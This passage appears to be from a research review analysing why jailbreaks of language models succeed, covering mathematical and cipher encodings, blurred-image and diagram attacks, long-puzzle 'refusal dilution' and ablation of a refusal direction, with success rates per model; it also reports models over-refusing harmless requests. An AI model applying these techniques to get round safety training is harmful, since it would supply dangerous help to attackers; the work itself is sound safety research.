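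The encoding was the same in both versions, so mismatched generalization of the code can't explain the change. A third-party framing works more like a role, which could reduce the weight the model gives to harm or its estimate of how likely harm is. Success rates for attacks that combine a code with such a framing therefore reflect at least two effects.

### Harmful requests as mathematics problems

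Unlike a code, which can be undone letter by letter, a mathematics problem can express a request's meaning through definitions and relations without keeping any of its words. Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics*, had GPT-4o rewrite 120 harmful questions as problems in set theory, algebra and logic, a method they called MathPrompt. The attack success rate averaged 73.6%, against about 1% for the plain questions. It ranged from 65.8% to 87.5% across 11 models, two of which they tested under two filter settings. Turning off Google's adjustable safety filters raised the rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro only from 74.2% to 75.0%.

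Bethany and colleagues also used a small separate model to convert the questions and their mathematical versions into vectors. The average similarity between a question and its mathematical version was 0.27, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. The researchers take this as evidence that the rewriting changes how a language model interprets the request. The evidence is weak because the small model was not one of the models under attack, and it can produce very different vectors for two texts that a stronger model would interpret as the same request.

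*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, May 2026) tested which part of the rewriting matters. In three of its encodings, a helper model reformulated the request as a real problem in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. The other three used a fixed rule to add surface mathematical notation while keeping the original words, either splitting them into the terms of an equation or a probability formula, or scattering symbols among them. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on 159 HarmBench requests. The last column averages the three surface-notation encodings, which were tested on four of the eight models.

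| Model | Plain request | Set theory | Formal logic | Quantum mechanics | Surface notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6 | 60.4 | 58.5 | 50.3 | 22.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 56.6 | 57.2 | 50.9 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4 | 65.4 | 61.6 | 49.7 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.4 | 59.1 | 60.4 | 44.7 | 9.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.0 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 21.4 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.9 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 14.5 | – |
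| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 67.3 | 58.5 | 59.1 | – |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 27.7 | 32.1 | 13.2 | – |

Deep reformulation averaged 46.3%, surface notation 11.0% and the plain request 10.0%. On the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, the averages were 55.9%, 8.8% and 7.1%. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o mini. Its rates were also higher on JailbreakBench, at 25% to 52%. Newer models weren't always safer, since Gemini 3 Flash did about as badly as any model tested. The test predates the models released in the second half of 2026, so its rates shouldn't be applied to them.

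### Whether the reformulation does the work

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reformulation defeats safety training but notation alone does not. They average deep reformulation over eight models and surface notation over only four. This mismatch matters little, because the gap is wider than published on the four models that received both: deep reformulation averaged 56.2%, surface notation 11.0% and the plain request 8.0%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, surface notation reduced harmful help from 10.7% to 1.5%.

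The final instructions also differed, which is a bigger problem. With surface notation, the prompt told the model to decode the message and answer it in detail. With deep reformulation, it asked for a solution and then a concrete illustration of that solution. The illustration turns the abstract problem back into something about the real world; without it, a model could solve the problem correctly and leave everything in symbols. Closing instructions mattered more than persona or scenario in the role-plays of *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, so a difference of this kind could account for much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that length, complexity and formatting also differed between the two families, but they don't mention the instructions. Giving both families the same ending would show how much of the gap the instructions explain.

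Prompt length alone probably isn't the explanation. When the researchers doubled each prompt's length by repeating the encoded text, the success rate fell by an average of 0.46 percentage points over 56 comparisons. But repeating the text also repeats any harmful meaning it carries, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of adding harmless material.

The data do support the negative half of the conclusion. Putting mathematical symbols around a readable request did little to reduce refusals in three of the four models, and in GPT-4o mini it reduced them much less than reformulation did.

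### Whether the answers serve the original request

A model that solves a mathematics problem has not necessarily given the help that the attacker wanted. The reformulation may have dropped details of the request, and the illustration may be about something harmless. (Answers under complicated covers may also be less accurate.)

In one example from the May test, the original request was for a persuasive article blaming the Korean War on South Korea alone. GPT-4o mini returned formal reasoning followed by a long passage of slanted history. This is close to the requested article, because the harmful content is an argument and any version of it will do. A request for a technical procedure depends on specifics, which an abstract problem may not preserve.

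The evidence for most of the answers is a label from an automated judge. Bethany and colleagues checked 100 labels by hand and agreed with 87. The May test had no human check, and a later paper by the same lead author, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), raises doubts about this kind of label. The researchers gave harmless requests in plain English to four small open models, and their judge counted 61% to 70% of the answers as successful attacks because it was mostly detecting whether the model had cooperated. They write that none of the attack success rates they had measured before is fit to report. They don't name the May figures, but all three researchers who ran the May test also co-wrote the later paper.

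A judge with this fault would especially exaggerate the success of deep reformulation, because a model can cooperate fully with an abstract problem without giving the attacker any harmful help. Cooperation usually does mean harmful help when the request keeps its original wording. The judge in the May test was probably not that crude, since models seldom refuse to do set theory and such a judge would have given GPT-5 far higher rates. Still, the 46.3% is best read as an upper estimate of how often the models gave the help originally requested.

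### Why harder codes can work better or worse

A simple calculation shows how difficulty can help an attacker up to a point. Let d be the share of encoded requests that a model manages to decode, and r the share of decoded requests that it refuses. A model can't comply with a request it hasn't understood, so the success rate is

d × (1 − r).

A harder code lowers d, the chance that the model decodes the request. It may also lower r, the chance that the model refuses a request it has decoded, because safety training is less likely to have covered that code. The chance that the model both decodes the request and complies is d(1 − r). With invented figures, this is 10% for an easy code (d = 1, r = 0.9), 45% for a moderate one (d = 0.9, r = 0.5) and 8% for a very hard one (d = 0.1, r = 0.2).

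Handa and colleagues measured decoding and attack success separately on 50 requests. GPT-4o decoded every request in Base64 but gave harmful help on only 10%, which suggests that OpenAI's safety training covered that encoding by 2024. When the letters of each word were reversed, it decoded 94% of requests and gave harmful help on 40%. Layering one code on another raised the highest rate of harmful help to 78%.

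Some of their other results don't fit the formula. Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded only 8% of the reversed requests but, according to the judge, gave harmful help on 66%. Handa and colleagues read some of the answers and found that models often recovered part of a sentence and guessed the rest, so a request can count as undecoded even though the model understood it. The judge may also have counted answers to something other than the original request. The codes don't explain all of the success either, because the prompts included a sentence that encouraged compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was already 66% with that sentence and no code.

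The best difficulty for an attacker depends on the model. In Berezin and colleagues' benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 18% at the easiest level to 31% at the hardest for GPT-4o, but fell from 58% to 31% for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o could mostly manage without hints and was quicker to refuse when the prompt spelled out the harmful word, whereas Mistral-Nemo needed the hints. Similarly, the quantum mechanics problems in the May test did not help an attacker against Vicuna 13B, an older and weaker model. It gave harmful help on 21.4% of these problems and 22.0% of the plain requests.

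### When the code itself looks suspicious

So far, an unfamiliar form has lowered the estimate of harm. It can also raise it. Let π be the share of harmful requests among prompts of a certain kind, and let L be how many times likelier the content that the model can make out is in a harmful request than in a harmless one. Bayes' rule gives

p / (1 − p) = L × π / (1 − π).

If the form of the prompt keeps the model from using the content at all, L is 1 and p equals π. For a prompt that looks like homework, π might be 0.01 (these figures are also invented), and a model with a threshold of 0.10 would help with every such prompt. For a message openly labeled as encoded, π might be 0.3, and the same model would refuse every one. In both cases the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

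*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* tested this by encoding both harmful and harmless requests. The researchers replaced many Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same and added a sentence announcing the encoding. They also tried adding the announcement to unencoded requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful and harmless requests that each model refused.

| Model | Plain (harmful / harmless) | Announcement only | Announcement and lookalike letters |
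|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 / 10 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 / 11 | 92 / 12 | 88 / 33 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96 / 16 | 98 / 46 | 93 / 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 / 1 | 60 / 12 | 91 / 64 |

Llama 3.1 refused nearly every request. This is not visible from the harmful requests alone, on which all four models appeared to resist the encoding well. Most of the increase in Llama 3.1's refusals came from the announcement, before any letters were changed. For Qwen2.5, changing the letters had an effect but the announcement did not. When asked, the models decoded the lookalike letters in 88% to 98% of cases, so they failed to use information that was available to them.

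With another encoding, which used bold mathematical letters, Tülu 3 refused only 44% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones. Wei and colleagues described this pattern in 2023. The same model thus refused too often under one unfamiliar encoding and too rarely under another, and either result would have been hard to predict from the encoding.

Tülu 3's developers published the model at several stages of its training, so it is possible to check whether further training closes the gap between plain and encoded requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* measures how well refusals track harm by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones. Between the first and last stages, this difference grew from 55 to 80 points for plain requests and from 20 to 46 points for requests written in lookalike letters. The improvement carried over to the encoded requests,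 mostly as fewer refusals of harmless ones, but the gap between plain and encoded requests barely changed, from 35 points to 34.

Reasoning can also close the gap, because a model can translate the request before deciding how to respond. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models with reasoning switched on wrote out the decoded request in plain English, and that the attack then failed to get past their safety training. The researchers therefore ran their experiments with reasoning off. Mismatched generalization would predict this result, since a trace that contains the request in English gives the model the kind of text its safety training covered.

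Other tests found a smaller benefit from reasoning. *MetaCipher* (2025) tried 21 codes on 12 models, and all but one of the reasoning models resisted better than the models without reasoning. Still, at least one code worked for 45% of requests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of them. Reasoning also lets a model read codes it otherwise couldn't. *Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) made the decoding progressively harder for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The success rate rose and then fell whether reasoning was on or off, but with reasoning on, the peak was higher and came at a harder level.

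## Whether the cover task uses up the capacity for checking

Mismatched generalization attributes the success of hard codes to gaps in safety training. But a hard code also takes more work to read, and that work might itself weaken refusal. On this view, a model uses the same limited processing to solve the cover task and to judge the request, so a harder task leaves less for judging. The cake model might refuse a request for a recipe when it is posed as easy arithmetic, but supply the recipe when the arithmetic is hard enough.

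*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this the cognitive-overload hypothesis. It compares the model to a person reading a pun, who often has to sound out the words before seeing the second meaning. The hypothesis draws on cognitive load theory in psychology, which holds that people reason worse when a task exceeds their working memory.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation per token. Each attention head also spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens, so any weight it puts on a puzzle is unavailable for the rest of the prompt. These limits don't prove that solving the puzzle competes with refusing the harmful request, because one layer can do many things in parallel.

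The decision scheme gives a rough idea of how much overload it would take. Let p be the estimate of harm after a full check, p₀ the estimate for an ordinary harmless prompt, and s the share of the check that the model still carries out. Suppose that overload pulls the estimate towards p₀:

p′ = s × p + (1 − s) × p₀.

With invented values of p = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.01, a model with a threshold of 0.10 stops refusing only when s falls below about 0.10, after it has lost nearly all of the check. If a role-play has raised the threshold to 0.40, the model stops refusing once s falls below about 0.44. Overload should therefore do the most damage when something else already discourages refusal.

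If the hypothesis is right, the difficulty of a cover task should matter more than its length. Irrelevant material should have little effect when the model can easily ignore it, and a model that finishes reading before it judges the request should refuse again. More capable models should also be harder to overload, since the same task takes up less of their capacity.

### Text that is hard to read

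Song and colleagues tested models that accept images as well as text. They put 770 harmful requests into a role-play, printed each one as an image and varied the resolution. At the lowest resolutions, the models couldn't read the text and gave almost no harmful help. At the highest, they read it almost perfectly and gave harmful help at a low rate. In between, the rate rose sharply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no harmful help when the role-plays came as ordinary text, but it did so for 42.9% of them at its worst resolution, where it could still transcribe 92% of the characters correctly. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 12.7% and 32.5%. (Both models date from 2025, so the comparison between conditions is more useful now than the rates.)

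Low-resolution images also take up fewer tokens, which might have affected the results. The researchers therefore padded the blurred images to the size of the clear ones, which multiplied the number of tokens by eight to ten. With padding, the attack success rate for blurred images barely changed on Qwen3-VL, from 67.4% to 69.4%, and fell slightly on ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6, from 47.1% to 42.1%. The rates for clear images of the same size were 35.1% and 4.7%. This is good evidence that difficulty mattered more than the number of tokens here.

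Most of the effect depended on the role-play. When the images contained only the plain request, lowering the resolution raised the rate of harmful help from 3.1% to 11.7% on Qwen3-VL and from 3.5% to 9.2% on Doubao. One would expect this if the role-play raises the threshold and the blur lowers the estimate of harm, but the result doesn't show why the blur would lower the estimate.

Mismatched generalization is another possible reason, since safety training may have included few blurred images. Song and colleagues argue against this with a two-dimensional map of the model's internal states, in which moderately blurred images are mixed with clear ones. Such maps distort distances, so two inputs can look close together even if the model treats them differently.

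The probe results are more informative. Probes trained on ordinary text detected harm in clear images in the early layers, but in blurred images only in deeper layers. The work of reading the blurred images may have delayed the recognition of harm until it was too late to affect the answer. But an unfamiliar input could cause the same delay even if reading and checking for harm don't compete for capacity.

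### Transcribing before judging

Song and colleagues' remedy was to prompt the model to transcribe the image, judge whether the text was harmful, and only then respond. Qwen3-VL's attack success rate fell from 67.4% to about 4%. On 300 harmless document-reading questions, the three models tested never wrongly refused, and their answers improved. However, outputs were 102% longer on average.

This result is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the prompt both separated reading from judging and told the model to look for harm. The size of the drop suggests that the second change caused much of it. Qwen3-VL gave harmful help for 31.4% of the same role-plays when they were presented as ordinary text, with no difficult image to read. If the prompt had only removed the reading work, the rate should have fallen to about that figure, not to 4%. A prompt that asked for a transcription without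 mentioning safety would show how much the separation contributes.

The Qwen3-VL model in this test was also a reasoning model, so it could have transcribed the image in its reasoning trace before judging the request, much as reasoning models did with the ciphers described earlier. It still gave harmful help most of the time, which suggests that being able to do the two tasks separately was not enough to prevent it.

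An instruction to check for harm isn't always enough either. In *StructBreak*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented harmful requests as dense diagrams and told the models to state each image's purpose and judge its safety before answering. On 20 requests, this lowered the attack success rate from 95% to 70% for GPT-5 and from 80% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4. For Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 100% to 95%, a difference of one request for each model. The instruction didn't ask for a transcription, which might explain the weaker effect. But even a transcription may not make a diagram's purpose obvious, as it usually does for a sentence.

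### Diagrams and irrelevant pictures

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an image could distract a model without giving it any work. They paired reworded harmful requests, written as ordinary text, with unrelated photographs. The table compares attack success rates for the text with photographs, the text alone, and the diagrams.

| Model | Text alone | Text and irrelevant photograph | Diagram |
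|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 41% | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38% | 37% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 38% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49% | 66% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 37% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 78% | 97% |

The photographs lowered GPT-5's rate from 38% to 28%, and the average from 51.7% to 47.8%. The overload hypothesis predicts that a picture the model can ignore won't help an attacker, and generally it didn't. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini, whose rates rose by 17 and 8 points.

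Luo and colleagues conclude that the load of working through the diagrams must explain why the diagrams succeed. Their control can't establish that, because the photographs it used left the request in one readable piece, while the diagrams scattered it over many boxes. The researchers also revised diagrams that failed against a test model, but not the photographs. Hiding the request and revising the diagrams that failed could account for part of the difference in success between the diagrams and the photographs.

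Simplifying the diagrams is a better test of whether difficulty matters. When the researchers cut them from about 40 boxes to at most 10, the rate fell by 14 points for GPT-5 but by only 2 to 4 points for four other models, and it rose by 20 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models' rates were already close to 100%, which could have hidden an effect of difficulty, but Claude's rate moved in the opposite direction from what overload would predict. Cutting the diagrams to five boxes or fewer lowered the rate by 30 to 74 points. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a threshold below which the models are no longer overloaded, but a diagram with five boxes also disguises a request much less, which could explain the drop.

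They also looked for competition directly, by measuring attention in two smaller models. With the diagrams, the share of attention going to the system prompt fell almost to zero in both. Yet the attack succeeded on only 16% of requests to one of them, Llama 3.2 11B. That model may have failed to understand the diagrams, so the low rate isn't necessarily a sign of resistance. Either way, reduced attention to the system prompt was not enough to make the attack work.

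The other small model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, had a rate of 57%, and all the larger models were above 80%. If stronger models had more capacity to spare, one would expect the reverse. Luo and colleagues suggest that weaker models never process a diagram deeply enough to become overloaded. That could be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it now fits whether stronger models do better or worse. A simpler explanation, as with the hardest codes, is that the weaker models often didn't understand the request.

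Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, found that irrelevant questions printed in an image led to more harmful help than irrelevant pictures on one Qwen3-VL model (52.7% versus 38.5% on average). Overload could explain the difference, since reading questions takes more work than ignoring pictures. However, the attacks also broke up the harmful request, and the gap was only about one percentage point on a larger model in the same family.

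### Distraction and extra work in text

The results so far all concern images and may not carry over to text. A model processes images through a separate encoder, and its safety training may cover printed words in images less well than ordinary text. A blurred page can therefore be both harder to read and less familiar, and the effects of the two are difficult to separate.

The evidence from text is thinner. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model refused 29.23% of short, single requests and 0.58% of long, redundant ones with several parts, but length and the number of tasks changed together, so the result doesn't separate their effects. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* found that longer reasoning about the same puzzle weakened the refusal signal in Qwen3-14B, as refusal dilution would predict, so length can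 matter by itself.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant text, either random documents or random chat histories, to jailbreak prompts from two known methods. The model didn't have to do anything with the added text. The table shows the average refusal rate across two collections of harmful requests.

| Model | No added text | Random documents | Random chat history |
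|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.3% | 75.9% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 37.6% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 49.0% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.0% | 43.0% | 57.5% |

Both Gemini models refused more often with either kind of added text. gpt-oss-120b refused slightly less often, and the results for DeepSeek-R1 were mixed. Refusal rates for harmless questions fell or stayed about the same, so the models weren't just refusing everything more.

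Lee and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text makes the signs of a jailbreak stand out, but they didn't test this. The added text may instead have weakened the attacks. A prompt that works by itself may work less well after several pages about something else.

The same kinds of text did make the models worse at ordinary tasks. Random chat histories lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score on 11 benchmarks from 77.8 to 62.5, while raising its refusal rate for jailbreak prompts from 38.1% to 43.1%. If answering and refusing drew on one shared capacity, text that lowered the scores this much should have lowered the refusal rate too. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, but less of one for a version in which only active work uses up the capacity, because a model doesn't need to solve a random chat history. Misleading text written to resemble the question reduced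 ordinary accuracy the most, lowering Gemini's average to 48.0, but Lee and colleagues left it out of the jailbreak tests.

In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (November 2026) measured how much active work reduces performance. Extraneous load comes from how a problem is presented, not from the problem itself, so their benchmark keeps each reasoning problem fixed and changes its presentation. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, chains of linked facts, and analogies.

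One change is close to a cover task because it gives the model a second task alongside the main question. The loss of accuracy was modest, at most 6.5 points for any second task on any kind of problem. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.2% when the model also had to count keywords, and to 85.1% when it had to do extra arithmetic. Remembering three words had no clear effect.

Making the main problem harder to follow reduced accuracy far more. When the researchers mixed up the sentences of several mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%. When they left a detail of a chain of facts for the model to infer, it fell from 91.3% to 54.4%. Mixing up the sentences didn't make the prompt longer, so length can't explain that loss.

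Gupta and colleagues didn't test refusal. But if refusal behaves like ordinary reasoning, an unrelated puzzle placed before a harmful request should weaken refusal less than a cover task that makes the model piece the request together. A model given such a task has to infer what the request is before judging it. These attacks might succeed because the harm is hard to find, even if the model has plenty of capacity left.

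They also trained a classifier to detect load from a model's internal activations. It recognized types of load it had seen in training much better than types it hadn't. For second tasks, and for distractors similar to the problem, it did little better than chance unless it had been trained on examples of that type. Different kinds of load seem to affect the models differently, which makes a single pool of capacity less plausible.

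### Cutting the computation directly

A more direct approach is to give a model less computation and see whether it still refuses. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) does this with an unusual kind of model that passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times. The operator can choose the number of passes, called loops, without changing the model's weights.

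One study used the same measure as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the difference between a model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained to reason, cutting the number of loops from four to one reduced this difference from 82.7 points to 13.3, or 16% of its original size. The model kept about 40% of its accuracy on school mathematics problems, and a probe for harmful requests kept 96% of its accuracy above chance.

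Many answers at one loop were too garbled to score, but refusal also fell at two loops, where almost all answers were readable. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 77.5% to 69.2%, while harmful help rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. In the three models compared most closely, refusal fell much more than harm detection. It also fell more than mathematical accuracy, though that difference was statistically clear in only one model.

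Refusal can therefore be unusually sensitive to a shortage of computation, as the overload hypothesis requires. But the shortage barely affected the model's recognition of harm, which should have worsened if the hypothesis were right. These models needed little computation to judge a request, but more to turn that judgement into a refusal.

A further experiment suggests that the shortage was only part of the problem. Standard safety training runs models at full depth. When Azizi and colleagues trained the models at randomly chosen depths instead, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests at one loop was 39.9 points, compared with 11.8 after standard training. A model from another family gave harmful help on at most 4% of requests at every depth from 1 to 32 loops. Models could thus still refuse often with a single loop if training had covered that depth, so the failure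 looks partly like another case of mismatched generalization.

These were small models, and a cover task doesn't remove any of a model's layers. The experiment shows how a shortage of computation could affect refusal, but not that cover tasks cause one.

### What attacks cost in answer quality

The clearest sign that complicated prompts use up capacity comes from answers, not refusals. In a study from Anthropic in May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, put multiple-choice biology questions inside 28 jailbreaks and measured how much accuracy the models lost. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak and benchmark. The relative loss is

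(accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without the jailbreak.

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance across five benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the most capable configuration tested, lost 7.7%. Stronger models lost less performance under the same burden, a pattern that was missing from the diagram study.

The losses were also larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark where reasoning helped most and 12.0% on the one where it helped least. Jailbreaks that added more tokens also tended to cause larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69. But token count is only a rough measure of difficulty, because a longer prompt often contains both a harder code and more instructions.

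Zhu and colleagues suggest that complicated jailbreaks compete for the capacity a model needs for multi-step reasoning, and that small errors then build up, but they say they didn't test this directly. Some of the loss in performance has a simpler cause, which is that the model couldn't read the question. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, and Haiku 4.5 couldn't decode some that the larger Opus 4.5 could. A model that misreads a question will often get it wrong however much capacity it has left. Competition better explains the results for the stronger models, which could usually read the questions but still lost more performance on those that required reasoning.

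Even if that explanation is right, it applies only to answering, not to refusing. The questions were harmless, so the models had nothing to refuse, and the study recorded only whether they chose the correct option. A model could lose a third of its accuracy under a difficult cipher and still recognize a harmful request, because Azizi and colleagues' results suggest that recognizing harm takes far less computation than solving a problem. A test of whether overload reduces refusals would put harmful and harmless requests inside cover tasks of equal length but different difficulty. If the hypothesis is right, the model should refuse fewer harmful requests as it makes more mistakes on the cover task.

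## Long puzzles and the weakening of the refusal signal

A cover task can be long without being hard. Suppose a user asks the cake model to solve a logic puzzle whose solution runs to twenty pages, and then to give a sponge cake recipe. If each step of the puzzle is easy, the overload hypothesis predicts little effect on refusal. Refusal dilution predicts a larger effect, because when the model starts its answer, the recipe request is a tiny part of the text that the answer depends on.

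Researchers can use open models to test whether long puzzles weaken the refusal signal. They can measure how much of the model's attention goes to the harmful request and how strongly its internal state favors refusal.

### How attention divides its weight

Before a model produces a token, each attention head gives every earlier token a score, which is higher the more relevant that token is to the head's current computation. A function called softmax turns the scores s into weights w that add up to 1:

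wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The head then averages the information from all the tokens, using these weights.

If a request has 20 tokens, the surrounding harmless text has 200, and all of them score equally, the request gets 20/220 of the attention, or 9.1%. With 20,000 harmless tokens it gets 0.1%. But heads don't score all tokens equally. If each request token scores higher than each harmless token by an amount g, and there are n harmless tokens, the request's share is

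20 × exp(g) / (20 × exp(g) + n).

| Score advantage g | Share with 200 harmless tokens | Share with 20,000 harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 66.8% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 12.9% |
| 7 | 99.1% | 52.3% |

A score advantage of ln 100, or about 4.6, can therefore offset a hundred times more harmless text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the general rule that a relevant token needs an advantage that grows with the logarithm of the text's length to keep a fixed share. But the advantage can't grow forever in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, because its scores have an upper and a lower limit. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that, with such limits, every token's weight eventually shrinks towards zero as the text grows.

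The proof doesn't establish the length at which this starts to matter. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document in very large collections to this spreading of attention, but a puzzle of a few thousand tokens is much shorter than those collections. The model also doesn't always lose the request when the request's own tokens get little attention, because later tokens can carry information about it. If the model writes "the user also wants a cake recipe" near the end of its reasoning trace, an attention head can pick up the request from there.

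### The refusal direction

In each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in the space of these states that controls refusal. They averaged the states for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

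r = (mean state for harmful instructions) − (mean state for harmless instructions).

They did this for every layer and for several token positions just before the answer. They then kept the difference that controlled refusal best on other instructions without changing much else. Dividing r by its length gives the refusal direction v, which has length 1. The refusal component R of a state h is the projection of h onto v:

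R = h · v.

Real states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the cake model's average state is (5, 4) for cake recipe requests and (2, 0) for other requests. The difference r = (3, 4) has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with the state h = (4, 3) has R = 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. Ablating the direction replaces h with h − Rv = (1.12, −0.84), whose refusal component is zero. Adding the direction replaces h with h + r.

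Arditi and colleagues tested both ablation and addition of the refusal direction on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. After ablation, the models gave harmful help they would otherwise have refused. After addition, they refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues caution that the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, and that the direction itself might represent something like harm or danger.

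Refusal dilution connects this direction to attention. Suppose that, in a given head, attention to the request adds a to the refusal component, attention to harmless text subtracts b, and the request gets a share w of the attention. The head then contributes

w × a − (1 − w) × b.

With invented values of a = 10 and b = 0.5, the contribution is about +0.45 when the request gets 9.1% of the attention and −0.49 when it gets 0.1%. If enough heads behave like this, a long stretch of harmless text could lower R until the model no longer refuses.

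### Attack success with long puzzles

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, the main study of refusal dilution, attached 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to long harmless puzzles and tested them on four reasoning models from 2025. The table compares the attack's success rates with those of the best of three earlier attacks on reasoning models.

| Model | Long puzzle | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
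| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 65% |
| Grok 3 mini | 100% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 22% |

The researchers told the developers of all four models about the weakness before publishing, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so the rates may not apply to current models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the targets.

These rates show that the attack worked, but they give little evidence about the effect of length. An automated search adapted the prompts to each target, so the successful ones may have had better wording as well as long puzzles. The prompts also made the request look like part of the puzzle. This disguise could lower the estimate of harm, p, and the puzzle could increase what is lost by refusing, as competing objectives would predict. The researchers would have to run the same prompts with short puzzles to separate these effects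 from that of length.

A pilot experiment came closer to varying length alone. It tested s1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on the same harmful instructions under three conditions. The attack success rate was 27% when a short placeholder replaced the reasoning, 51% when the model reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long, step-by-step reasoning.

The trend is steep, but it isn't good evidence that harmless text dilutes the refusal signal, because this experiment had no puzzle. The model was presumably reasoning about the harmful request, so a longer trace would have repeated the harmful content more often. The last condition also added an instruction to work hard on the problem, which may have made the model more likely to finish the task. Studies that control reasoning length more carefully have had mixed results.

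The researchers also ran the attack on GPT-5 mini at three levels of reasoning effort, with 50 requests. It succeeded on 72% at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. The largest difference is four requests, which could easily be due to chance.

If harmless reasoning dilutes the refusal signal, the attack should work better when the model reasons more, and it should work poorly at minimal effort, where the trace is very short or missing. Neither happened. The puzzle in the prompt could cause some dilution without any trace, but then a long trace should add more. The effort setting doesn't fully determine trace length, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of length. But it shows that the attack works on this model with very little reasoning, which makes disguise or competing objectives more likely explanations for much of its success.

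### Controlling refusal in a reasoning model

To study the mechanism, the researchers used Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers. They extracted a refusal direction using the method of Arditi and colleagues and found it was strongest at layer 25. Ablating it raised the rate at which the model helped with harmful requests on JailbreakBench from 11% to 91%. Adding it to the model's states for harmless instructions cut compliance from 94% to 1%.

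This shows that the direction strongly affects refusal in Qwen3-14B, but not that long puzzles work by weakening that direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation increased help with harmful requests less reliably in four other reasoning models than in models without reasoning, and that it also damaged the models' general abilities.

One reason may be that the trace can preserve a refusal even when someone changes the model's internal state. Yang, Meier and colleagues tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Changing the internal state reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original trace, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote a new trace under the changed state. About half of this last effect remained when they kept the new trace but stopped changing the state.

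In such a model, a low refusal component doesn't determine whether the model refuses, because the trace may already contain a sentence such as "I shouldn't help with this". A long puzzle might also affect refusal by changing what the model writes about the request in its trace, and measuring R at a single token would not detect that change.

### The refusal component as the trace grows

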